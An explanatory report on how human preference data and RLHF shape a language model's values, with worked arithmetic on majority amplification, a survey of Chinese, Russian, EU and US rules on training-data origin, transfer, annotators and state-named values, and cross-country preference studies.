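# National limits on preference and fine-tuning data, and whose values language models learn

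## How does feedback from people put values into a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers build it in two phases. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which developers then train further on fine-tuning data. This data consists of example answers, ratings, and records of which of several responses to the same prompt a person preferred. These records are called preference data, and the people who write, rate or compare responses are called annotators. A few dozen annotators can shape how a chatbot answers millions of people about religion, family or politics. Some countries now have rules on where such data may come from, where companies may keep it, who may label it or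 which values it must carry.

The second phase changes behaviour more than knowledge. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both name George W. Bush, but the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the second phase, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

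### The stages in order

Human judgement enters pretraining only indirectly, through the people who wrote the web pages and the developers who choose which ones to keep. The later stages of training took their standard form in 2022, when OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Laboratories have added much since, but Lambert still treats the InstructGPT method as the canonical recipe. OpenAI was also unusually frank about who did the judging.

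Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors first wrote answers to prompts. The researchers then trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate such answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, puts the contractors' judgement directly into the model through the wording, tone and advice in their answers.

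Next, the contractors produced preference data by ranking four to nine candidate responses from earlier versions of the model for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this method gathers many judgements with little work. Ouyang and colleagues used the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical estimate of how much the contractors would like the response.

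In the last stage, the language model responded to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage used the reward model's scores instead of labels from annotators. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At the largest size, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining.

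In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors, researchers and OpenAI's customers all shaped the feedback data. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About 96% of the material was in English. The contractors agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons, but most comparisons went to a single contractor to save money, so the data seldom recorded their disagreements. The researchers wrote the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and picked contractors partly for agreeing with their own labels. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had been admitted from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

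Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on these particular contractors. They split them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the groups used in training to 69.6% on the held-out group. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on which of these contractors are used. But they had all passed the same screening, so the test provides little evidence about whether their preferences would match those of, for example, retired farmers in Brazil.

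Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same data as RLHF but drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In theory, DPO and RLHF produce the same model, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that this holds only under an implicit assumption, and that DPO can fail without it. The comparisons, which are the same in both methods, affect whose values a model learns more than the choice of method does.

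### Written principles and machine judges

Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement in 2026 costs a dollar or more, and sometimes more than ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. So developers have handed much of the work to models.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback to train a model. People write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and developers use the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. Then a model picks which of two responses better follows a principle, and its picks replace human comparisons in RLHF. Newer methods include rubrics, which are prompt-specific checklists that a judge model applies to each response. For mathematics and code, developers can often do without preferences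 and reward answers that pass a program's checks.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) describes a training pipeline that doesn't require annotators to compare responses. One Claude model writes documents that describe a constitution's rules in various settings, and another writes questions to which one of the rules applies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is given the constitution and answers the questions, and the researchers keep only the answers that fit it. During reinforcement learning, a third Claude model checks each new answer against the constitution and sets the reward.

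Human values still enter through the people who draft the principles and through the judge model's earlier training, which also relied on annotators and principles. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI feedback is less noisy but more systematically biased. Forty contractors will sometimes disagree with each other, whereas a judge model can apply the same slant to a million comparisons. Lambert also reports that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, which companies still regard as a major technical advantage.

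### How a preference becomes a probability

Suppose a user asks whether to take a good job abroad or stay near an ageing parent. Response X recommends the job and response Y recommends staying. In country A 80% of annotators prefer X, and in country B 30% do. (The countries and figures are invented.)

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(X preferred to Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y))

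Here r is the score that the reward model gives a response, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Developers train the reward model to give scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair of responses, the best gap is the one at which σ equals the share of annotators who chose X. For country A that gap is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and for country B it is ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. If a developer pools equal numbers of annotators from both countries, 55% prefer X and the gap is 0.20.

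The reinforcement learning stage needs a second formula. A model that chased the score alone would drift towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A large β holds the model close to where it began, and a small β lets it go far. As Rafailov and colleagues set out, this problem has an exact solution: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Dividing the expression for X by the expression for Y gives

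odds of X over Y after training = starting odds × exp((r(X) − r(Y))/β)

Suppose the starting model gives X and Y equally often. The table shows how often the trained model gives X for two values of β.

| Annotators | Share preferring X | Reward gap | Model gives X (β = 0.5) | Model gives X (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 1.39 | 94% | 99.9999% |
| Country B | 30% | −0.85 | 16% | 0.02% |
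| Equal pool | 55% | 0.20 | 60% | 88% |

Every row has the same prompt, two responses, base model and algorithm. Only the pool of annotators differs, so it determines what advice the user gets. If country A supplies fewer than 40% of the annotators, the pooled majority switches to Y, and so does the model's usual advice.

Training also exaggerates the majority's preferences. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that this kind of training raises the annotators' preference share to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5 the power is two, so odds of four to one in country A become sixteen to one. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means powers of ten to a hundred. At β = 0.1, a 20% minority preference almost disappears. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no penalty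 at all, the best policy is to give the top-scoring response every time, so the model would always give the response preferred by the majority, even a majority of 55%.

These results describe the optimum, and a real training run stops somewhere short of it. Real models also seldom start out equally likely to give either answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) found with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, that a strong initial lean can outweigh the annotators' preferences. Some exaggeration of the majority's preference is also useful. In the well-known preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attributed much of that to random error. Siding firmly with the majority helps cancel out such errors, as a vote would. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a popular misconception,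 which a model shouldn't repeat half the time just because half of people believe it. But the formula treats moral disagreement the same way it treats random error.

Pooling makes this worse. A reward gap of 0.20 could come from two countries that disagree sharply or from one country where hardly anyone cares which answer they get, and the reward model gives the same number for both. Slocum and colleagues propose correcting the exaggeration with Soft Preference Learning, which splits the penalty in two so that a developer can control the variety of responses separately from how closely the model stays to its starting point. At one setting, and with even starting odds, the model would give X exactly 55% of the time. Quality began to suffer at settings that favoured variety this strongly, and they used an intermediate setting in practice. Even a model that matched the pooled 55% exactly would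 fit neither country A, where 80% want X, nor country B, where 30% do.

### What value surveys measure

To judge whether a model resembles the people of a country, researchers need a measure of those people that does not come from chatbots. Most use the World Values Survey (WVS), which grew out of the European Values Study (EVS). The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded the WVS in 1981. Its subjects include democracy, tolerance of foreigners and ethnic minorities, gender equality, religion, the environment, work, family and national identity.

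Work on language models usually uses the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, from 2017 to 2022, as its reference. Under the survey's rules, each national team drew a representative sample of adults. The target was an effective sample (the size after allowing for the sampling design) of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants and at least 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China or Brazil. Anyone who had lived in a private household in the country for six months was eligible, whatever their citizenship or language, so the results describe residents rather than citizens. Most interviews were face to face. Teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, so speakers of smaller languages may have had to answer in another language.

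The name Integrated Values Survey (IVS) is used for two different data files. In the European Values Study's *Integrated Values Surveys (IVS) 1981-2022*, it refers to four decades of merged data from the European Values Study (EVS) and the World Values Survey (WVS), covering 466 surveys in 118 countries and territories, with 666,907 respondents. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which turns survey answers into training data, uses the name for the latest round alone. That file, the WVS's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024), covers 92 countries and territories and 156,658 respondents, of whom 97,220 come from the WVS.

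Only some of the questions in these surveys concern values that matter for a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the questions into 59 groups. Some groups concern what people ought to do, such as whether to put family before leisure. Others concern how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, or what respondents do themselves, such as how often they attend religious services. The researchers kept the 41 groups about what people ought to do, reasoning that the rest give no guidance on what a model should recommend. Even in these groups, respondents were answering an interviewer, and a person who holds traditional views might still want a neutral chatbot.

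Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel condensed the answers into two scales, the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first, including freedom from family obligations when people plan their lives. The question about the job abroad falls on this second scale. In a factor analysis of ten survey indicators, the two dimensions accounted for more than 70% of the variation between countries. That figure concerns national averages, and people within one country can differ widely on both scales. The map's makers also pass judgement on the data by describing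 the worldwide drift towards secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression".

### Values, language and knowledge

A model can write a language perfectly without reflecting the values of most people who speak it. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work that found regional models "fluent but foreign", with local grammar and American values. Factual knowledge of a culture doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect its values either. A model might describe Hindu mourning customs accurately but offer only secular advice about rest and time when a user in India mentions a death in the family.

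Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give a nearly identical example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. When a user writes about struggling with a loss, a chatbot could reply by appealing to the user's faith or by saying that healing takes time, and different groups of users prefer different replies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models already know about other values. When they asked a single model for four responses that reflected diverse values, traditional answers appeared far more often than when they sampled four responses without that request, which seldom produced them. A quiz on festivals or a translation test would not detect this default, because a model can pass both and still give the secular reply every time a user leaves the choice open.

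## What do laws require about where training data comes from and who labels it?

A government that wants chatbots to give different default answers can regulate the data developers train on, the people who label it, or the finished model. China now regulates all three. But no law in force in China, Russia, the European Union or the United States confines all training data to one country. A Russian bill of March 2026 came closest by setting a condition of this kind for models seeking a special status, but the government removed the condition in June.

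Existing rules fall into four kinds. Origin rules concern which country training data comes from. Transfer rules limit sending data out of a country or require companies to store it there. Annotator rules concern who may label data and what training or tests they need. Value-conformity rules require data or model outputs to agree with values the state names.

| Kind of rule | What it binds | What it leaves free |
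|---|---|---|
| Origin rule | The countries from which developers take training data | The opinions in that data |
| Transfer rule | Where companies store data and where they send it | What the data contains and, usually, the import of foreign data |
| Annotator rule | The training, testing and duties of annotators, or their nationality | The prompts and candidate responses that annotators receive |
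| Value-conformity rule | The content of training data or of a model's answers | The source of the data, and any question that the named values don't settle |

One kind of rule seldom achieves the purpose of another. For example, a rule on cross-border data transfers can keep citizens' ratings on local servers while developers in the same country train their models on ratings bought abroad.

### Russia's abandoned origin rule

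The Russian bill of March 2026 created two privileged categories of large model, "sovereign" and "national". To qualify, a model had to be trained in Russia, on Russian data and under the direction of Russian citizens and companies. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, companies replied that no Russian model met all the criteria for sovereignty, because all of them used foreign components and open datasets. The companies also expected higher costs and slower launches, and warned that development would move to other countries.

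In June the government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13. The shorter version no longer required models seeking either status to be trained exclusively on Russian data or developed solely by Russian citizens, though the developer still had to be a Russian company. It also dropped a ban on cross-border AI services, as the law firm Denuo explains in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

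The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the shorter bill on 8 July. The president signed it, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the law covers only general-purpose models that have at least a billion parameters and serve as a basis for other software.

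The law kept the two categories but defined them by who builds the model. Both require a Russian developer, which Denuo describes as a company in which the Russian state, or Russian citizens with no second nationality, control more than half the votes. The developer of a sovereign model must carry out all of the development itself, including the training, and be able to reproduce it. A national model may contain openly licensed foreign components, and Denuo gives the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. According to the government's summary in Российская газета's *Григоренко* (2026), a Russian developer must determine the national model's essential characteristics.

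According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), almost all major Russian models derive from foreign ones, so the national category was probably necessary in practice. A developer can now take a Chinese base model, fine-tune it on preference data from any country and still apply for national status. The rules are less clear for sovereign models, because a dataset bought abroad might count as a foreign component.

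The law makes Russian data easier to obtain but doesn't forbid foreign data. Developers of sovereign and national models get simplified access to state datasets. They may also copy works for training if they obtained the copy lawfully or the work is openly available without a paywall or other technical barrier. The law doesn't mention payment to authors, and Denuo assumes this use will be free.

The law could also bring these developers customers, because from 1 March 2027 the government may name cases in which organisations can use only sovereign or national models. The bill's explanatory note mainly mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be longer. Systems that already contain other large models on that date have until 1 September 2032 to switch, if they keep and process their data in Russia. Anyone not covered by the named cases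 may keep using foreign models.

### China's mixing rule

China has the most detailed rules in force, and they appear mainly in three national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China. All three took effect on 1 November 2025:

- GB/T 45654, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services.
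- GB/T 45652, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), covers data for pretraining and fine-tuning.
- GB/T 45674, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), covers annotation.

Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped to draft all three, and DeepSeek helped with GB/T 45654.

Under GB/T 45654, a company that needs foreign training data must ensure it is "reasonably combined" with domestic data. Each language and each type of data, such as text or images, must also have several sources. The Chinese word for "foreign" here means outside mainland China, so newspapers from Hong Kong and Taiwan count as foreign.

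GB/T 45652 applies the mixing rule to each batch of data, in fine-tuning as well as pretraining. A batch that contains foreign data must also contain a reasonable proportion of domestic data, so a company can't satisfy the standard by pretraining on a mixture and then fine-tuning only on American preference data. SAMR doesn't define a batch, but companies must keep batches apart and label them so that their contents remain traceable. This suggests that a batch is a large bundle of data rather than the small group of examples an algorithm processes at each step.

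Neither standard sets a ratio of domestic to foreign data. An assessor checks the company's records to confirm that the proportion is reasonable. For diversity, GB/T 45652 requires each source, domestic or foreign, to supply at least 1% of the data of its type.

The missing ratio matters for preference data. In the earlier example of the job abroad and the ageing parent, the model's usual advice changed when country A supplied fewer than 40% of the annotators. A "reasonable" domestic share could be above or below 40%, so a company could obey the mixing rule and still produce a model that follows mostly foreign preferences.

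SAMR's definitions also leave unclear what makes a preference record foreign. The location of a website roughly indicates where its pages come from, but a single comparison might combine a prompt from a user in Chengdu, two candidate responses from an American model and a rating from an annotator in Nairobi. Companies would have some of the relevant facts, because GB/T 45652 calls for them to record the provider, version and date of any AI service whose output they collect for fine-tuning.

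#### How recommended standards get their force

The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, which a company may in principle ignore, but licensing makes that difficult. Under China's binding Interim Measures for generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, trace both duties to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. SAMR wrote GB/T 45654 to support the filing, testing and evaluation of such services, so a company that follows it can readily show that its service is acceptable.

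How closely companies follow the standards is harder to establish. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China follow them on using conversations for training, which is on by default until the user turns it off. Compliance with this rule is weak evidence that companies follow the more burdensome ones, because this rule suits them. The translators of GB/T 45654 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

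The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A university or company that develops a model without offering it to that public is exempt, so the Measures do not restrict the mixture of data used to train a research model.

### Who may label data

China's annotator rules don't mention nationality or residence, so an annotator in Kenya could qualify. Under GB/T 45674, annotators must complete safety training and pass a test before they start work. The test covers relevant laws, the task's rules, annotation software, recognising safety risks, and data security. The organiser must retrain and retest annotators regularly or when the rules change substantially, and must suspend or remove those who fail. The test favours people who live in China because it covers Chinese law and is probably in Chinese.

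The standard defines preference annotation much as RLHF uses it, but two other requirements limit how far annotators' preferences reach the model.

China's GB/T 45674 standard sets out how to handle disagreement between annotators. It divides the work among people who label, reviewers who check the labels, arbitrators and supervisors, and nobody may both label and review in the same task. When annotators disagree about an item, an arbitrator makes the final ruling, and the organiser submits the approved result, discards the item or sends it back. InstructGPT's data seldom recorded disagreement. A Chinese company that follows the standard keeps a record of the arbitration, but its model still learns from a single ruling. That is sensible for factual questions, such as the boiling point of water. But if three annotators in ten would advise someone to stay near an ageing parent, arbitration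 can remove their view before training begins, and training then exaggerates the majority's preference further.

The other requirement is that, in preference data meant to make a model safer, the preferred response may not contain any of the safety risks that SAMR lists. The organiser can't use a response that contains one as the good example, even if an annotator sincerely prefers it. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail the check, the organiser must discard the batch.

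SAMR's examples are mostly uncontroversial. When a user asks how to download pirated software, the preferred response refuses and cites copyright law, while the rejected one gives download addresses. When a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine, the preferred response explains why it is physically impossible. When a user is planning a trip to Beijing, the preferred response describes the city's sights, while the rejected one recommends Nanjing instead.

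#### What changed from the 2024 draft

An earlier version, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), was a draft for public comment and never took effect. CSET's translation uses the term "comparison data" for preference data. It defines annotating this data as rating or ranking positive and negative examples, or several responses to one prompt, to improve a model through reinforcement learning or other methods. The draft recommended that at least 30% of fine-tuning annotation concern safety, and it gave preference to Chinese-made annotation platforms. The final text lowers the recommended share to 3% and drops the preference for Chinese platforms.

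The change is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the final text also recommends at least 200 safety items for each of 31 kinds of risk. That comes to 6,200 items if each item covers one risk. In a dataset of 33,000 items, the number of prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, 6,200 items would be about 19%, compared with 990 items at 3% and 9,900 at 30%. The 3% share exceeds 6,200 items only in datasets of more than about 207,000 items.

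### Which values the state names

The Interim Measures require providers and users of generative AI services to uphold "socialist core values", officially a list of twelve broad ideals that includes prosperity, equality, patriotism and friendship. Few people anywhere would reject most of these ideals, and the list would do little to help an annotator choose between two answers.

GB/T 45654 turns the phrase into something that a company can test. Its heading on violations of socialist core values covers eight kinds of content:

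- incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- harm to national security, interests or image
- separatism, or harm to national unity and social stability
- terrorism or extremism
- ethnic hatred
- violence, obscenity or pornography
- false and harmful information
- anything else that the law prohibits

The rest of the 31-item list consists of nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights and two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information.

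These categories determine which data a company may use. Before collecting from a source (a website, supplier or open dataset), the company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it falls under any of the first 29 categories, the company may not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection and then filters everything it keeps. When assessors examine the filtered data, at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 or more items must pass human inspection, and 98% of a larger sample must pass automated checks.

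The 5% limit can also indirectly restrict where data comes from. Harm to the national image is one of the categories that count towards it, so a foreign newspaper that often criticises the Chinese government could exceed the limit, while a foreign cookery site would easily stay under it.

The finished model must also pass a test. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 categories, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the risks. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, so it can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, culture and history.

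Most everyday moral questions fall outside this list. A model can advise someone to take the job abroad or to stay with the parent without breaking any of the 31 rules. The rules also leave open many subjects in the World Values Survey, such as how much weight to give work, leisure or religion. On these subjects, companies and their annotators decide what the model recommends.

China's standard GB/T 45652 recommends that companies check fine-tuning data, including prompts, labelled data and the outputs of other models, for conflicts with "human values or ethics", though assessors treat this check as optional. Under a separate clause, companies should align models using data that fits human values or ethics. The standard doesn't list these values or call them Chinese, so the clause gives companies little guidance where moral traditions differ.

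#### A binding rule for companion chatbots

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules that apply the values requirement directly to training data. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. The draft called for datasets that conform to socialist core values and embody "excellent traditional Chinese culture", according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

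The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The text, available in Japanese translation as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), keeps the requirement about socialist core values for both pretraining and fine-tuning data but drops the one about traditional culture. The dropped requirement would have come closer to a rule about where data comes from, because companies would have had to seek out Chinese cultural material as well as remove forbidden content.

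The final rules also ease the limits on learning from users. The draft would have required separate consent before a company trained on user data, which Geopolitechs predicted would make such data almost impossible to obtain. The final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information, so companies can continue to learn from many of their Chinese users' reactions.

Unlike the three standards, these rules are binding. A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches such a service, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and the assessment must cover how it handled its training data. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health has been harmed. The fines are small for a large company, but the authorities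 can also order a provider to stop the service. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, so they don't cover most general uses of a chatbot.

#### Russia's test of traditional values

The Russian government dropped the requirement for Russian data but kept the requirement that a sovereign or national model comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A presidential decree of November 2022 lists these values, which include patriotism, a strong family, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material.

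This list could affect ordinary advice more than China's categories do. A tester who applied "a strong family" strictly might object to a chatbot that always recommends taking a job abroad, while a lenient tester might look only for insults to the family as an institution. The result depends on the test questions and how the answers are marked, both of which the law left to the government.

The Russian Ministry of Digital Development's rules for checking AI models against traditional values were still a draft decree on 30 November 2026, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). In August, BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) had reported plans for testing laboratories whose approval would give developers access to state support, including government contracts.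 The test would be voluntary, and *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (Antipov, 2026) specified that it would affect only models seeking sovereign or national status.

The test may become less voluntary after March 2027, when the government can start reserving some uses for models that have passed it. Developers who want customers for those uses will need to pass the test, but they can train on any data that produces a passing model, including foreign preference data.

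The United States has also used government purchasing in this way. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order doesn't specify which data developers must use, and it doesn't restrict what private customers buy.

### Where companies may keep and send data

Transfer rules are the most common of the four kinds, and governments usually justify them on grounds of privacy or national security. They can still affect whose values a model learns, because they make it harder for foreign developers to obtain some people's preferences.

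In Russia, developers of sovereign and national models must process users' requests and keep data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The older law on personal data also applies. Thotahewage and Tarasenko explain that it requires companies to first collect Russian citizens' personal data in a database inside Russia, and to notify the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, of transfers abroad. Even typing personal data into a foreign chatbot may count as one. These rules hinder an American company that wants to learn from Russian users, but they don't prevent a Russian company from importing American preference data.

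China sorts data exports by sensitivity. The Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）* sets out the process for the city's free-trade zone. Officials list the controlled data for each industry. The most sensitive data needs an official security assessment before it leaves the country. For other listed data, a company files a standard contract or obtains a certification.

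National rules from March 2024 exempt an ordinary company from these procedures if it sends abroad the non-sensitive personal data of fewer than 100,000 people in a year and the data isn't on the state's list of "important" data. A group of annotators the size of InstructGPT's 40 contractors would be far below that limit. Users' prompts are harder to export under this exemption because they involve many more people and often contain details about health or money.

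A foreign laboratory may find it harder to collect preferences in China than to export them. Under Chinese rules from 2004, foreign organisations may not run market or social surveys in the country themselves. They must commission a licensed Chinese institution, and a social survey needs official approval in advance. The rules predate language models, and it is unclear whether paying people to compare chatbot answers counts as a survey, though asking a thousand people which advice about marriage or religion they prefer would look much like one.

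#### Meta's pause in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies send personal data abroad if the European Commission considers the destination's protection adequate, or if they use safeguards such as standard contracts. It doesn't require companies to store the data in Europe. The EU's AI Act doesn't require data to come from a particular country. It requires datasets for high-risk systems to suit the place where people will use the system, and data from elsewhere can sometimes meet that requirement.

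The best-known European dispute about training data arose from another part of the GDPR, which requires a legal ground for any use of personal data. In June 2024 Meta was about to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe without asking for their consent, relying instead on the GDPR's "legitimate interest" ground. Privacy campaigners complained, the Irish data protection regulator asked for a delay, and Meta paused the plan.

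Meta argued that without European users' posts, its models would not properly understand Europe's languages, cultures or trending topics. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead with training on them, after an opinion from the EU's data protection authorities on how the GDPR applies to AI models. In May a court in Cologne refused to stop it, and training began at the end of that month. Users could fill in a form to object to the use of their posts.

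Meta had a commercial reason to make this argument, but part of it is plausible. A model can learn slang, local jokes and the names of regional politicians from public posts. This is mostly knowledge, and learning it doesn't necessarily change the advice a model gives by default. The posts also contain opinions, but they don't record which of two chatbot answers a European would prefer.

For almost a year, a privacy rule kept a large amount of European writing out of one company's training data. A European rule on the origin of training data would have aimed to get such writing included.

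#### The American rule on bulk data

In the United States, a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits access to Americans' sensitive personal data by six countries, including China and Russia, and by companies and people with ties to them. It applies above set quantities, such as health or financial data on more than 10,000 people or biometric data on more than 1,000. It bans some transactions, such as sales by data brokers, and allows others if they meet security requirements.

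Contracts with suppliers fall into the second group, so the rule can affect annotation. If an American developer hired a Chinese firm to label the medical conversations of 20,000 patients, it would have to prevent the firm from seeing identifiable records. If the firm instead compared different answers to prompts that contained no sensitive data, the rule wouldn't apply, and the developer could train its model on the preferences of annotators in China.

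## How much do people in different countries want different answers?

The effect of foreign preference data on a model depends on how differently people abroad want a chatbot to answer. General value surveys don't measure this, so several research groups have asked people in different countries to judge chatbot responses.

### Conversations with 21 models

The best-known early study is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each participant wrote their own prompts for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the first prompt of each conversation in about 50 words each. The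 participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the top-rated model.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot. Being factual averaged 89 out of 100 and writing well averaged 87, with little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, and the ratings varied widely. So people disagree about whether a chatbot should share their values, as well as about which values it should have.

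The models' rankings shifted between regions. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this movement may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that the order of the top ten also changed when they ranked the models using random groups of 100 participants. The topics people raised also differed by region. For example, Americans brought up abortion more often than people from any other region. This matters because some models handled controversial topics much better than everyday requests. A regional ranking therefore depends on what people happened to ask about as well as which answers they wanted.

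### Choosing a model on other people's behalf

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for another. They call the result "welfare", meaning how satisfied people are with the chosen model. The analysis has four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, such as 100 American men.
2. Average the group's ratings of each model and select the model with the highest average.
3. Look up how a second group, such as Americans who aren't men, rated that same model.
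4. Repeat with many random draws to see how often the second group ends up with a model it likes less.

In an invented example, men give model P an average rating of 70 and model Q 65, while women give P 55 and Q 68. A group of men selects P, which leaves women with a model they rate at 55. An evenly mixed group selects Q, because its average is 66.5 against 62.5 for P, and this choice lowers the men's rating by 5 points and raises the women's by 13.

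The real results partly followed this pattern. Groups of 10 selected a poor model more often than groups of 100, and groups of men made worse choices for the American population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

No model came close to satisfying everyone. In the United States, the most popular model won 45% of the time when it appeared. It was usually compared with three others, so it would have won about 25% of the time by chance. Results in Britain were similar.

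This analysis is sometimes relevant to arguments about national data, but it doesn't compare countries. Kirk and colleagues ran it separately within the United States and Britain, the only countries where they had census-matched samples. They have no figures on how a model chosen by Americans would suit Kenyans, or on how a national sample compares with an international one. Their groups also chose among models that had already been trained, whereas the ideal experiment would train a new model on each group's feedback.

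### Sixty everyday prompts in five countries

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of differing topics by drawing every participant's prompts from the same set of 60. The prompts covered everyday uses such as productivity tips, a funny wedding toast or help with talking to one's mother, and each participant saw 20. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for the study. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region.

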